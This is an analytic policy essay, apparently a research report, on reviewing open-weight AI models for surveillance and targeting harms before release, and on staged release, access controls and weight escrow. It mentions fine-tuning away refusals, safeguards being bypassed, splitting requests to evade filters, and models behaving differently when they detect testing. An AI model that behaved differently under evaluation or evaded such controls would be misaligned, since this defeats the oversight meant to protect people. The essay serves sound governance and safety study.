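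| Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons | Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risk | Licence if the exporter knows of such a use | Possibly, as a "national security risk" | Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons and limit the spread of nuclear ones |
| Hacking | Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risk | Commerce controlled two hosted models for 18 days and may do so again | The original trigger | Criminal law in most countries |

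## What would an enhanced review examine, and who could refuse release?

No law clearly requires a developer to ask, before releasing a model, whether a ministry will use it to trace protesters or an army will use it to choose targets. A developer that wanted to ask would need an enhanced review, which goes deeper than its normal release checks. The review would begin when a model meets a trigger. Reviewers would name the likely users and uses, test the model on those uses with its refusals removed, estimate how much it adds to what the users can already do, and consult the people at risk. Someone would then make a decision, record the reasons, and revisit the decision later. Two works from 2026 on open-weight models describe most of the technical steps, although both focus on other dangers.

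### Naming the users

The meaning of a test result depends on whom the testers have in mind. A model that can't help a first-year student make a pathogen may still save a trained virologist months of work. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, therefore proposes that developers describe the people they are worried about before testing. Each description covers six attributes, each with four or five tiers: skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

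One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate microbiologist who works alone for several months, with a university laboratory and less than $1,000. This person already knows the science, so testers should check whether the model helps with long planning tasks, and should recruit participants with similar expertise. Another is a group of five criminals who are good with AI but know little about their targets. Testers should check whether the model speeds up this group's research on a target. A policy that called both "moderately capable" would not show that they need different tests.

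Many policies are that vague. In April 2026 Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers. Magic described an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. But others wrote only "low-skilled" or "well-resourced", and at least three described no attacker at all. Developers of open-weight models such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had published almost nothing of the kind, although they can't correct a mistake after release.

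Zhang's taxonomy covers only hacking and CBRN weapons, but a reviewer could apply it to an interior ministry. A large ministry would score near the top on almost every attribute, with hundreds of staff, its own data centres, more than $10 million and years to spend. This suggests that the ministry hardly needs a model's knowledge and would mainly use the model to save labour. But the six attributes leave out much of what makes the ministry dangerous, such as whether it can demand phone records, already owns the cameras, or can arrest the people it finds. Reviewers would have to add legal powers, access to data and court supervision.

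Even if a small police department scores low on AI skill, reviewers should recognize that it could get around the model's refusals by hiring a contractor or downloading a copy that someone else had already altered.

### Testing without refusals

Tse and colleagues recommend, in their framework for open-weight models, testing the most harmful version that a capable user could make from the published weights. Testers fine-tune away the model's refusals, try other alterations such as editing individual weights or merging it with another model, and then measure what the result can do. Auditors need full access to the weights to make these changes, because sending the model questions only shows how it behaves in its original form.

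For Heron, testers could film volunteers walking around a town and ask an altered copy to follow one of them from camera to camera. They would record how often it found the right person, how often it picked the wrong one, and how much each search cost. They should test the whole job as well as its parts, since a step such as splitting video into frames looks harmless on its own. To test targeting support, they could plant a few important facts, such as a family's return to a building, in a stack of invented intelligence reports and count how many of the model's summaries left them out.

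Reviewers should run these tests on hosted models too. The developer keeps control of a hosted model's refusals but may agree to relax them for a government customer.

The testing budget also affects the result. Zhang cites work by Britain's AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when testers let them generate more text. A test with a small budget can therefore underestimate what a ministry could do with the model, since a ministry has the resources to run every frame through it several times.

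A good test result is weaker evidence of safety than a bad one is of danger. Zhang quotes the machine learning professor David Krueger, who told a Canadian parliamentary committee that current tests can show that a model is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Testers may have missed a technique that a user will find later. Models are also getting better at recognising when they are being tested, as Tse and colleagues note, so a model may behave differently after release.

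### What Inkling's tests covered

Inkling is a good comparison because, like Heron, it accepts images as input and anyone can download it. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives the release date as 15 July 2026 and describes it as a general-purpose model for developers building AI applications.

Thinking Machines ran three sets of internal tests. One covered CBRN weapons and hacking, including whether the model could apply its knowledge in realistic settings. Another covered a broad range of misuse, both in direct requests and in tasks where the model used tools. The last paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The pairing is sensible because a model that refuses everything would pass a test made up only of harmful prompts.

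Scale AI, Handshake AI, FAR.AI and Apollo Research ran the outside tests, which covered risks ranging from general misuse to scheming. Thinking Machines reports that none of them found a meaningful increase in real-world risk over existing open-weight models, or meaningfully weaker safeguards.

It is unclear whether any of this covered surveillance. Thinking Machines' *Model Acceptable Use Policy* forbids surveillance, tracking or profiling of individuals "without authorization", so the broad misuse tests may have included some requests of that kind, but the company doesn't list them. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, lists test areas ranging from flattery to sabotage, but surveillance and targeting are not among them. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American developers.

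The gap is clearer in the worst-case tests, for which Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of Inkling to comply with harmful requests but reports running them only on its CBRN and hacking tests. Someone may have checked that the original Inkling refuses to track a person, but the company has published no result on how well an altered version would do it. A test based on the usage policy might also have missed police use, because the police could argue that a warrant or a public order law counts as authorisation.

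This doesn't mean Thinking Machines was careless, since it did most of what Tse and colleagues recommend and their framework has the same gap. The framework's "red lines", the outcomes that should stop a release, cover hacking, biological and chemical dangers, mass manipulation and loss of control over AI. A developer could follow the whole framework without testing for surveillance or targeting.

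### Estimating what the model adds

Reviewers then have to estimate the model's marginal risk. Tse and colleagues suggest comparing a new model with existing ones and matching the depth of the review to the result. A model more capable than the best closed models would get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one far behind them would need only a simple check.

For surveillance, reviewers should also compare what an agency could do with the model to what it does now. Suppose a police force has 3,000 hours of footage. An officer watching at double speed for 37.5 hours a week would need 40 weeks to view it, so the force will search all of it only when investigating a very serious crime. If Heron can search it overnight, the force could look for everyone who attended a march.

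Tse and colleagues consider three sources of risk: what the model can do, the setting in which people use it, and the kinds of people who might cause harm with it. They weigh the combined risk against society's ability to absorb harm, which they call resilience. A release is too dangerous when the combined risk exceeds that resilience.

This works reasonably well for hacking, where resilience means measures such as security patches and backups. For surveillance, resilience means independent courts, newspapers and lawyers, all of which a repressive government can weaken. Resilience also differs between countries, but published weights are available in all of them. A threshold that suits a country with strong courts would therefore be too lenient for many other places where people will run the model.

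Comparing each model only with the previous one can also miss a gradual increase in what a ministry can do, since ten releases might each add a little and each pass. Tse and colleagues therefore advise developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time. A fixed baseline would make the trend easier to see, as in OpenAI's test of whether a harm was possible with the tools available in 2021.

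### Asking the people at risk

Technical tests can't reveal much about how police in a particular country treat the people they find. Under the 2011 UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should carry out human rights due diligence. This means looking for harm that their products might contribute to, acting on what they find, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. They should also consult people who might be affected, not just customers.

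Before releasing Heron, a developer might talk to exiled journalists, defence lawyers and groups that record civilian deaths. A lawyer might know that the police already combine phone records with number plates, which would tell testers what data to give the model. But a protester may be in danger if the government learns of the meeting. Exile groups can help with this, although exiles may not know what has changed since they left. A developer may also not want to describe an unreleased product, and confidentiality agreements can help with that.

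Sahoo and colleagues argue that people at risk should have votes, not just be consulted. They propose paying community representatives $50 to $100 an hour and giving them interpreters and independent lawyers. This support would help people who can't afford to spend days reading technical reports, but it doesn't settle who can speak for a community whose members disagree, or how to stop a government from sending its own representative.

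### Recording the decision and returning to it

Tse and colleagues sort the possible decisions into three zones. The developer publishes the weights in the green zone, restricts access or widens it gradually in the yellow zone, and suspends the release in the red zone. The decision to publish weights depends mainly on whether the risk would still be acceptable after users had removed the safeguards.

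Zhang suggests that a developer publish its descriptions of likely attackers in advance, then explain in each model's documentation how its tests matched them. An outside auditor would check both and enter them in a public register, with sensitive details removed. Economists use a similar register for trials, because researchers who don't commit in advance can choose to report only the results they like. For surveillance, advance commitment would make it harder for a developer to claim, just before signing a police contract, that the police had never been a concern.

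A review can also go out of date. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests after any material change to a model's training, design, available tools or method of release. A new kind of customer should prompt them too, because a model reviewed as a writing assistant may end up in a targeting system. After a later review, a developer that hosts the model can change the terms or withdraw access, but one that has published the weights can apply the findings only to its next model.

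### Why military uses need a different standard

Tests like Inkling's measure what a model can do. Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors also ask how often a system fails at a particular job and whether those failures are rare enough. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that military AI should have to meet the same kind of standard.

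The US military already has such standards. One of them, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and minimise the rest. Testers check that a system meets its specifications and that it does its job in real conditions without unacceptable risk. The evidence may go into a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. Khlaaf and Myers West complain that AI companies have borrowed the term for much looser claims, such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without saying what would count as one or how unlikely it should be.

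Established standards can be much more precise. Engineers use four safety integrity levels to describe how reliably a protective system works when needed. At the lowest level it fails between 1% and 10% of the time, and at the highest no more than 0.01%. If a tool were meant to warn a targeting team whenever a report mentions civilians, then over 10,000 reports that mention civilians it would miss between 100 and 1,000 warnings at the lowest level and at most one at the highest.

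Khlaaf and Myers West also give an example of a mistake that a general ability test would not find. An Israeli algorithm estimated how many civilians were in an area from the mobile phones connected to nearby towers. It did not account for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Testers would notice the problem only if they compared the estimates with the number of people actually there.

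Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks and political institutions should decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies now do both. This is a good objection, but a public debate about acceptable civilian deaths would be hard to hold when armies classify the error rates.

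Their argument implies limits on what a review before release can achieve. Aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general, and for the same reason a developer can't certify a general-purpose model as safe for war. The army would have to test the complete system, including its data, its other software and the officers who use it. The developer can supply test results and state clearly that it has not assessed the model for targeting.

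Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a benchmark because AI systems fail differently from people and less predictably. That is a reason not to rely on the human comparison alone, but an army considering a summarising tool still needs to know how many warnings its analysts miss. Error rates are less useful for judging surveillance, because a system that always identified the right dissident would meet any reliability target and still lead to that person's imprisonment.

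### What happened to ethics boards

A review may achieve little if nobody involved can stop the release. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes what happened to several boards that companies set up for ethical oversight. Google closed its external council a week after announcing it, following protests about some of the members. Axon, which sells Tasers and cameras to police forces, had a board on policing technology for three years. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned in 2022 after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them first.

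These boards could only advise. The only board Schuett and colleagues found with binding powers was Meta's Oversight Board, which decides what may stay on Facebook and Instagram. An external board can acquire such powers through a contract and is more independent than a committee of employees. An internal committee gets information more easily, but management can dissolve it. An internal committee can still matter if management listens to it. DeepMind's played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

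Even a contract can't physically stop a company from publishing a model. The company would at worst be liable for breaking the agreement, and people would have copied the weights by the time a court ordered it to pay. To block a release, a board would therefore need some control over the upload itself, such as a system that requires the board's approval before anyone can publish the files.

Time is another problem. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year. Part-time members can comment on a general policy, but they would struggle to check whether a developer had tested its model properly. Schuett and colleagues expect qualified people who will work full-time to be hard to find and expensive.

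### The proposal for a veto

Sahoo and colleagues want institutions to have a formal power to refuse harmful transfers and uses of AI research. They write mainly about universities, funders and the websites that host models, but a company could adapt the design. Their example is a university committee of eight: three researchers, two experts in ethics or policy, two community representatives and a lawyer. Any committee member, faculty member or outside community representative could ask for a decision. The committee would have 30 days to decide, a veto would need five votes, and the reasons would be public.

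A researcher could appeal a veto to a separate board that included outside experts and community representatives. The board could overturn the veto if the committee had made a factual or procedural error. The committee would also review every veto after a year. Sahoo and colleagues argue that affected communities should control such bodies, but in this example the communities hold only two of the committee's eight votes, so they could not impose or block a veto on their own.

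The proposal limits vetoes to risks defined in advance. These include autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, mass surveillance of political opponents or ethnic minorities, and breaches of human rights law or the laws of war. One sample rule for weapons requires both a direct application and some sign of military interest, such as defence funding or an approach from a defence organisation. It exempts general research if there is no specific evidence of a weapons application.

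That exemption protects researchers from speculative accusations, but a similar one for surveillance would probably exempt Heron. Heron is a general-purpose model with many civilian uses, and evidence that a ministry was using it to track protesters might appear only after people had downloaded it. The proposal is also weakest for releases on public websites, where mistakes are hardest to correct. It includes licence conditions, access controls and records for these releases, but doesn't specify a committee vote. A company that adapted the design should require a vote before publishing the weights of any model that met a trigger, even if no army had yet shown interest.

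The closest precedent is the review board for medical research. American regulators required these boards after the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. A board can stop a study before it begins, and researchers accept this as routine. But Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that these boards consider only the people taking part in a study. The boards have no authority over harm to outsiders from later uses of the findings, which a surveillance review would have to judge.

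### A toy model of the veto

Sahoo and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to argue that ethics reviews fail without a veto. It begins with the idea that nobody feels responsible when many people share a decision. If six organisations are involved, each holds a sixth of the responsibility. The model also gives each of the other five a 0.95 chance of coordinating. The share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is therefore:

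0.95<sup>5</sup> / 6 ≈ 0.13

The next part concerns restraint, *r*, which runs from 0 (accept all military work) to 1 (accept none). An organisation gains prestige from restraint but also pays for it, and it can profit by taking work that its competitors refuse. If the competitors' average restraint is *s*, its payoff is:

0.8(1 − *r*)*s* + 0.3*r* − 0.6*r*<sup>2</sup>

The payoff is highest when 0.3 − 0.8*s* − 1.2*r* = 0. If all organisations behave alike, *r* equals *s*, and restraint settles at 0.3 / (0.8 + 1.2) = 0.15. The model multiplies documentation, enforceability and restraint to get the share of harm prevented. With full documentation, this is 1 × 0.13 × 0.15, or about 2%.

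A veto changes the result because the model then sets enforceability to 1 and restraint to the level the veto enforces. The table shows the results under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Documentation | Enforceability | Restraint | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six organisations, no veto | 1 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 2% |
| One organisation, no veto | 1 | 1 | 0.15 | 15% |
| Veto enforced at half strength | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
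| Veto fully enforced | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Veto fully enforced, but no documentation | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0% |

The model assumes that the veto is enforced, so it illustrates the claim that vetoes work but doesn't prove it. It doesn't include a committee that votes the wrong way or a company that ignores the vote. Its numbers for coordination, prestige and cost are also assumed rather than measured.

The model still helps show what the argument depends on. A single developer deciding whether to upload its weights is closer to the second row than the first, so shared responsibility is less of an excuse and weak incentives matter more. The last row is also plausible, because a committee that knows nothing about an AI model can't use its veto well.

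The payoff formula fits the written argument less well. Sahoo and colleagues say that unrestrained competitors undercut organisations that show restraint. In the formula, an organisation does best with a restraint of 0.25 if its competitors show none, and with no restraint if they are fully restrained. This describes an organisation taking advantage of its competitors' restraint, rather than a race in which the least restrained organisations push the rest to show less restraint.

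### Capture, delay and poor foresight

A government might use a veto to suppress research into its own abuses, or a company might fill the committee with friends. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge these risks, and their safeguards include narrow triggers, mixed membership, public reasons, appeals and expiry dates. They also say the alternative is no governance at all, but that is an overstatement because some laws and usage policies already apply. Narrow triggers and public reasons are probably the most useful safeguards, because they let outsiders check a decision against the rule and object if it doesn't match.

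Sahoo and colleagues estimate that a review takes 30 to 60 days, which they consider modest for research that takes years. The delay matters more to a company that releases a new model every few months, and to a rescue team that could use the model now. Much of the work could start earlier, however. Tse and colleagues recommend beginning risk analysis before training, and reviewers don't need a finished model to describe its likely users or talk to people at risk.

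The rules must also say what happens if the committee misses its deadline. For defence grants, Sahoo and colleagues would let the project go ahead, which gives its supporters a reason to stall. Letting a release go ahead is reasonable for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it later. If the developer plans to publish the weights, it should have to wait when the committee misses a deadline, and the rules should limit how often the committee can extend that deadline.

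Poor foresight is a harder problem, and Sahoo and colleagues don't directly address it. Even specialists can struggle to judge a model they know well, and a committee that meets for a few days is unlikely to do better. Zhang notes that Anthropic, after extensive tests in early 2026, could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

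Reviewers of surveillance uses can safely assume that some police forces will try a model like Heron, so they don't have to predict a rare disaster. They will find it much harder to predict how many forces will try it, how well it will work and how many people will suffer. They could write down numerical forecasts and check them later, but they would learn slowly from downloadable models because the use of these models is mostly invisible.

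If a committee wrongly holds back Heron's weights, blind users and search teams may lose a useful tool for a while, but the developer can publish the weights later. Nobody can reverse publication if the committee wrongly approves it. Reviewers who are unsure should therefore prefer a release that the developer can still withdraw.

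## How would staged release, restricted access and escrow work?

A developer that is unsure about a model can choose an option between publishing the weights and keeping them secret. Staged release widens access in steps, each depending on what the developer learned from the last. Restricted access limits a model, or some of its abilities, to users the provider has checked or purposes it has approved. Under weight escrow, the developer deposits the weights, or the keys that decrypt them, with a third party that releases them only when agreed conditions are met. Developers have used the first two mainly to guard against disinformation, hacking and biological weapons, while weight escrow remains mostly an idea. All three are harder to use when the user causing concern is a government.

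### GPT-2 and staging by size

Staged release became a familiar idea with GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. It feared that people would use such models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI then published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

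Outside researchers used the intervals between releases to study the risks. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10, and OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to publish the largest. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the largest model's text, but considered the detector too unreliable to use alone. The company reported no strong evidence of misuse.

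The delay did not stop others from replicating GPT-2. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, an article from the time, reports that two Brown University graduate students replicated the model with no background in language modelling.

Each step was also a download, so OpenAI could cancel later releases but couldn't withdraw a model it had already released. Releasing smaller models first makes sense if larger ones are more dangerous, as OpenAI expected them to be for fake news. But surveillance may not need the largest version. The protest-monitoring tool that OpenAI found in 2025 was written for a small version of Llama. If Heron's developer published it in four sizes, the police might find that the second-smallest recognises a red coat well enough.

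The lack of reported misuse would also be less reassuring for surveillance than it was for spam, because people notice spam but may never learn how the police traced them.

### Stages that begin with a hosted model

Thinking Machines recommends a different kind of staging. The provider keeps the weights on its own machines while it gives access first to a few vetted organisations and then to the public through a monitored service. It may then release the weights. The table lists the stages the company describes, with an example of what each could mean for Heron.

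| Who gets access | What the stage is for | What it could mean for Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted defenders, who can send requests | Finding weaknesses and repairing them before a wider release | Groups that protect journalists test how easily Heron traces their own volunteers |
| Vetted defenders, who can also fine-tune | Building tools that detect and block attacks | They build software that warns people which photographs reveal where they live |
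| Vetted safety researchers, who can study the weights | Finding out how safeguards fail and what the model can do without them | They measure how well an altered copy follows someone from camera to camera |
| The public, through a monitored service | Seeing how people misuse the model while the provider can still step in | The developer counts attempts to trace people |
| Anyone, by download | Letting people run and change the model themselves | Police can use it without the developer's knowledge |

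In hacking, the defenders in the first row are usually companies that own software, but in surveillance they would be the people whom the police might trace, or groups working on those people's behalf. A developer that copied a cybersecurity programme unchanged might invite the police instead, since police forces also describe their work as security.

Thinking Machines says a staged release need not end with the model available for download, and that each stage should widen access only when the evidence supports it. The company has not yet decided what evidence would be enough, how to treat uncertainty, what should halt the process, or how to measure whether society is ready. It plans to publish criteria and stop conditions later. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether it is staging a release carefully or just launching a product slowly.

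A stop condition for Heron could be a simple rule: the weights stay private if the developer links more than ten accounts that try to follow people across cameras to security agencies or their contractors. Suppose the developer hosts Heron for six months, blocks 60 accounts for such attempts, and links 15 of them to these agencies or contractors. Without a rule, a developer that wanted to publish could call 15 a small number. If it had written the rule down beforehand, it would have to follow it or explain publicly why it had not. The count would still miss some agencies, because an agency that expected to download the weights later would have little reason to reveal its plans during the hosted period.

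Governments could also require staged release. *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the NTIA, an agency in the US Commerce Department, lists this as one option, along with requiring official approval before a developer publishes weights. One commenter wanted developers to withhold weights until a hosted version had been in use for long enough without substantial harm. This test would work better for fraud than for repression, which can take years to come to light.

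### Who may download the weights

Özcan and colleagues propose tiers based on how dangerous a model is. Most models would remain open to everyone. If a model crossed a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in an isolated sandbox without getting the weights. The most capable models might never be safe enough for any open tier.

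The restricted tier is modeled on medical databases such as UK Biobank, which give approved researchers access to sensitive data under security rules. The comparison is reasonable, but those rules are meant to protect the people described in the data, while Heron's developer wants to protect people whom a user might later search for. A researcher could keep the weights secure and still use them to trace protesters.

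A vetted user could also pass the files on. A university laboratory, for example, could give them to an interior ministry it works with. The Centre for Future Generations, where Özcan and colleagues work, accepts that applying the database model to AI "would require careful new design".

### What does a delay buy?

The best case for staging comes from computer security. If a model can find flaws in software, delaying its wider release gives the software's owners time to repair them, and those repairs also protect against attackers who get the model later. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works this way. In April 2026 the company gave Mythos Preview, its model with unusual hacking abilities, to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The launch partners include Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation.

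By 2 June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was inviting about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries to join. Finding flaws was now so quick that checking, reporting and repairing them had become the bottleneck. The head start was limited, because Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

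In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, anyone else yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. It released Fable 5 to the public a week later, with safeguards that researchers at Amazon soon got around. The company may have had good reasons to think Fable 5 was ready, but the episode shows how much a staged release depends on the developer's judgement of when to take the next step.

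Repression has no equivalent of a software patch, because people can't change their faces or the route they walked last Saturday. Delaying a model's release could still help in some ways. The European Union's limits on searching stored footage will apply from December 2027, so a model released after that would reach European police under stricter rules. Anonymous writers could delete old posts that might identify them, although copies may survive elsewhere. Lawyers and journalists could learn what the model can do before the police have it.

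But the police can also use the delay to collect footage, and whatever they keep will be searchable when the model arrives. A city with 1,000 cameras records 24,000 hours of footage a day. Delay helps in computer security because repairs leave attackers with less to exploit, but it gives the police more to search in a country that stores its footage and has no plans to change its laws.

For targeting, the value of a delay depends on whether anyone uses it to run tests. An army could spend six months measuring how often Heron's summaries omit a report of civilians, and drop the plan if the results were bad. It could also spend that time connecting Heron to more drones. The developer could withhold the next stage until it sees the results, but an army may refuse to share them, and an army already at war is unlikely to wait.

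### How restricted access works

Restricted access doesn't have to be temporary. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) begins with a question about which parts of a virus's surface human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, but so might someone who wants to make a virus that evades the immune system. A filter that checks only the wording of the question has no good way to decide whether to answer, so Wybitul proposes checking the user as well.

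The system would work in four steps:

1. Experts sort sensitive knowledge into categories, by field and level of risk.
2. The provider chooses a check for each category. Basic biology might need none, gene-editing protocols proof of identity, and details of viral surfaces a biosafety certificate.
3. As the model answers, a classifier works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. If the user hasn't passed the check, the system refuses and explains how to get verified. In borderline cases it may answer but keep a closer record.

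This would make it harder to split a forbidden project into innocent-looking questions, because the system would refuse the sensitive ones by default. An identity check costs less than $2 per user, and Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. These are estimates for a proposal that nobody had built in full.

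The tradeoff looks much worse for Heron, because the category "finding a person in a picture" would cover a large share of image requests. Wybitul concedes that some harmful knowledge may break down into parts that harmless users need. Surveillance is a clear example. A narrower category, such as following one person through footage from several fixed cameras, would affect fewer people, but the police could get around it by sending one frame at a time.

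### OpenAI's three levels of access

In computer security, OpenAI already runs something similar. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access to the model GPT-5.5. Ordinary users get the model with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get fewer refusals on tasks such as analysing malicious software. A small group gets GPT‑5.5‑Cyber, the most permissive version, in return for stronger verification, closer monitoring and limits on approved uses. People with the most permissive access must also protect their accounts against phishing, because anyone who took over an account would also gain its access.

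OpenAI illustrates the levels with a software flaw that is already public. The ordinary version refuses to write code that exploits the flaw. The version for verified defenders writes the code and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but refuses to try it on a live website, which GPT-5.5-Cyber will do. OpenAI says GPT-5.5-Cyber is not meant to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5 and mainly refuses less. The programme therefore restricts access by varying what the model refuses rather than what it can do. This would make little sense for an open-weight model, because users can remove the refusals themselves.

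For each request, OpenAI wants to know who is asking, which system they want to attack, and whether they have permission. In computer security these questions usually have answers, because a website's owner can authorise a test and a provider can ask for proof of ownership.

The man in the red coat has no owner who could give permission for the search, and he would presumably refuse it himself, so the police would need another source of authority, such as a court order. A provider that adapted the programme to Heron could ask for the order's number, the crime under investigation and an end date before it allowed a search across cameras. This would mean more work for both sides, but perhaps not much more than a phone company does when the police ask for call records. The safeguard would also depend on the court, because a valid order doesn't show that a search is justified if judges approve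 every request.

Wybitul warns that a monitoring system that links users' real identities to their requests could itself expose them to surveillance and leaks. For Heron, the records would also contain the faces of the people the police had searched for. A provider that kept every frame to check for abuse would build up a second archive of protesters, which a government could demand or a hacker could steal. It would be safer to keep the order number, time and length of each search, and to delete the images soon after an auditor had sampled them.

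### Why vetting lets governments in

An access programme meant to keep out dangerous users could admit a government ministry that is looking for a group of exiled journalists and turn away the journalists. The ministry has verified papers, and its contractor has an office, a bank account and perhaps a security clearance, so both pass most identity checks easily. The journalists, who want to know how the model might expose them, may have none of these and may not want to give their names.

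Experience with hacking models fits this pattern. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports, citing two unnamed sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview while Anthropic restricted it to around 40 organisations. Anthropic had named only 12 of them. British intelligence agencies say they have access through the country's AI Security Institute. Reuters could not immediately verify the NSA story (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). A later round of Glasswing members included NATO, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac.

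None of this was a failure of vetting, since the NSA has networks to defend and other members were mostly using the model to look for flaws in their own systems. But the agency's work also includes breaking into other people's systems, and Axios found it unclear how the agency was using Mythos. A spy might prefer to leave a flaw unrepaired in order to exploit it. A programme that admits an agency for defensive work needs a way to notice when the agency uses the model for attack, and an agency that works in secret is unlikely to provide one.

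Other programmes are open to governments by design. OpenAI offers a biology model to vetted developers and US government partners, according to its May 2026 *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*. This is sensible because governments run the laboratories and hospitals that would respond to an epidemic. OpenAI also seeks governments as ordinary customers. In September it waived licence fees and halved usage charges for federal, state, local and tribal governments, according to its *Expanding AI access and cyber defense*. Many local governments run police forces, and a company seeking their business has a commercial reason to interpret its own access rules generously.

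Vetting also fails when people who were never approved gain access. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident database, *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), records that unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside contractor. Police forces and ministries may buy through contractors too.

A government may also take over the vetting of users, as the Trump administration did in June with GPT-5.6 and Mythos 5. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). A list of users chosen to serve US interests may keep a model away from foreign armies, but it can hardly protect Americans from their own police or foreigners from the US military.

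Restricted access is still useful against surveillance and targeting. The Iran-linked user who compiled handbooks on US naval forces did so through an Anthropic account, although Anthropic doesn't offer the service in Iran. Strict identity checks would have made that harder. Checks can also stop private stalkers, rogue employees and small spyware companies. For state customers, the provider should mainly check what they intend to use the model for. It could approve one task at a time, make approvals expire, and publish a list of the public bodies with access. A spy agency would object to being listed, but a city police department would have little reason to.

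### Escrow for software and for models

Escrow is an old arrangement in the software business. A hospital that depends on a small company's program may worry that nobody could maintain it if the company went bankrupt. The company therefore deposits the program's source code, the human-readable version, with a neutral agent. If the company fails, the agent gives the code to the hospital.

Some firms now sell the same service for AI. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* describes depositing model weights, prompts, training data and settings with a third party, so that a customer's automated systems can keep working if it loses its supplier. The aim is to guarantee access, which is nearly the opposite of what a safety regulator would want. A badly written agreement could undo a provider's control. If the escrow agent had to release the weights whenever the service stopped, a police force that the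 provider had suspended for tracing protesters might claim that its suspension met that condition.

Escrow can support governance in two ways. A third party can control who runs a model by withholding its weights, or the keys to them, until someone meets conditions such as passing a review. Alternatively, the developer can deposit a copy of the model for inspectors to examine while the model remains in use, which provides evidence about what people ran.

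Neither design is well developed. No public proposal appears to set out a complete weight escrow scheme, with named holders, release conditions, security standards and a dispute procedure, let alone one aimed at surveillance or targeting. The existing pieces come from work on other problems, such as stopping dangerous training runs and protecting companies' trade secrets.

### Model locking

The closest proposal is model locking, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) discusses as part of a plan for pausing AI development. Special chips would encrypt the weights during training so that the weights never left the chips in readable form. The developer could train and test the model but would need a decryption key to publish it or move it elsewhere. An oversight body, such as a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a group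 of evaluators, would issue the key after assessing the risks. The scheme could also require several parties to approve a release together.

This relies on encryption, which turns a file into what looks like random numbers. Anyone can store or copy the encrypted file, but only someone with the key can turn it back into a working model. Heron's weights might fill several hard disks, while the key would fit on a slip of paper, so the key is easier to guard.

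Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme does not prevent misuse by the laboratory that trained the model, which can still run it on its own approved chips. This is a serious gap for surveillance, because an interior ministry that trained a model, or took control of a company that had, would not need anyone's permission to run it. The scheme also requires manufacturers to build new secure processors and governments to make developers use them. Al Ramiah and colleagues do not assume that either the technology or the political will is ready.

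Encrypting a model before release also gives no protection once the key holders approve publication. They hand over the key, the developer posts the decrypted weights, and the release is as permanent as any other.

### Keeping weights locked while people use them

Another approach keeps the weights encrypted even after the customer has them. It uses a secure enclave, a sealed part of a chip that can run a program without letting the machine's owner read what is inside. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* describes how this works with its hardware. The model's provider sends out encrypted weights and sets a policy for which software may use them. The customer's machine then produces an attestation, a signed statement from the chip about what it is running. A key-management authority releases the decryption key to the enclave only if the attestation matches the policy.

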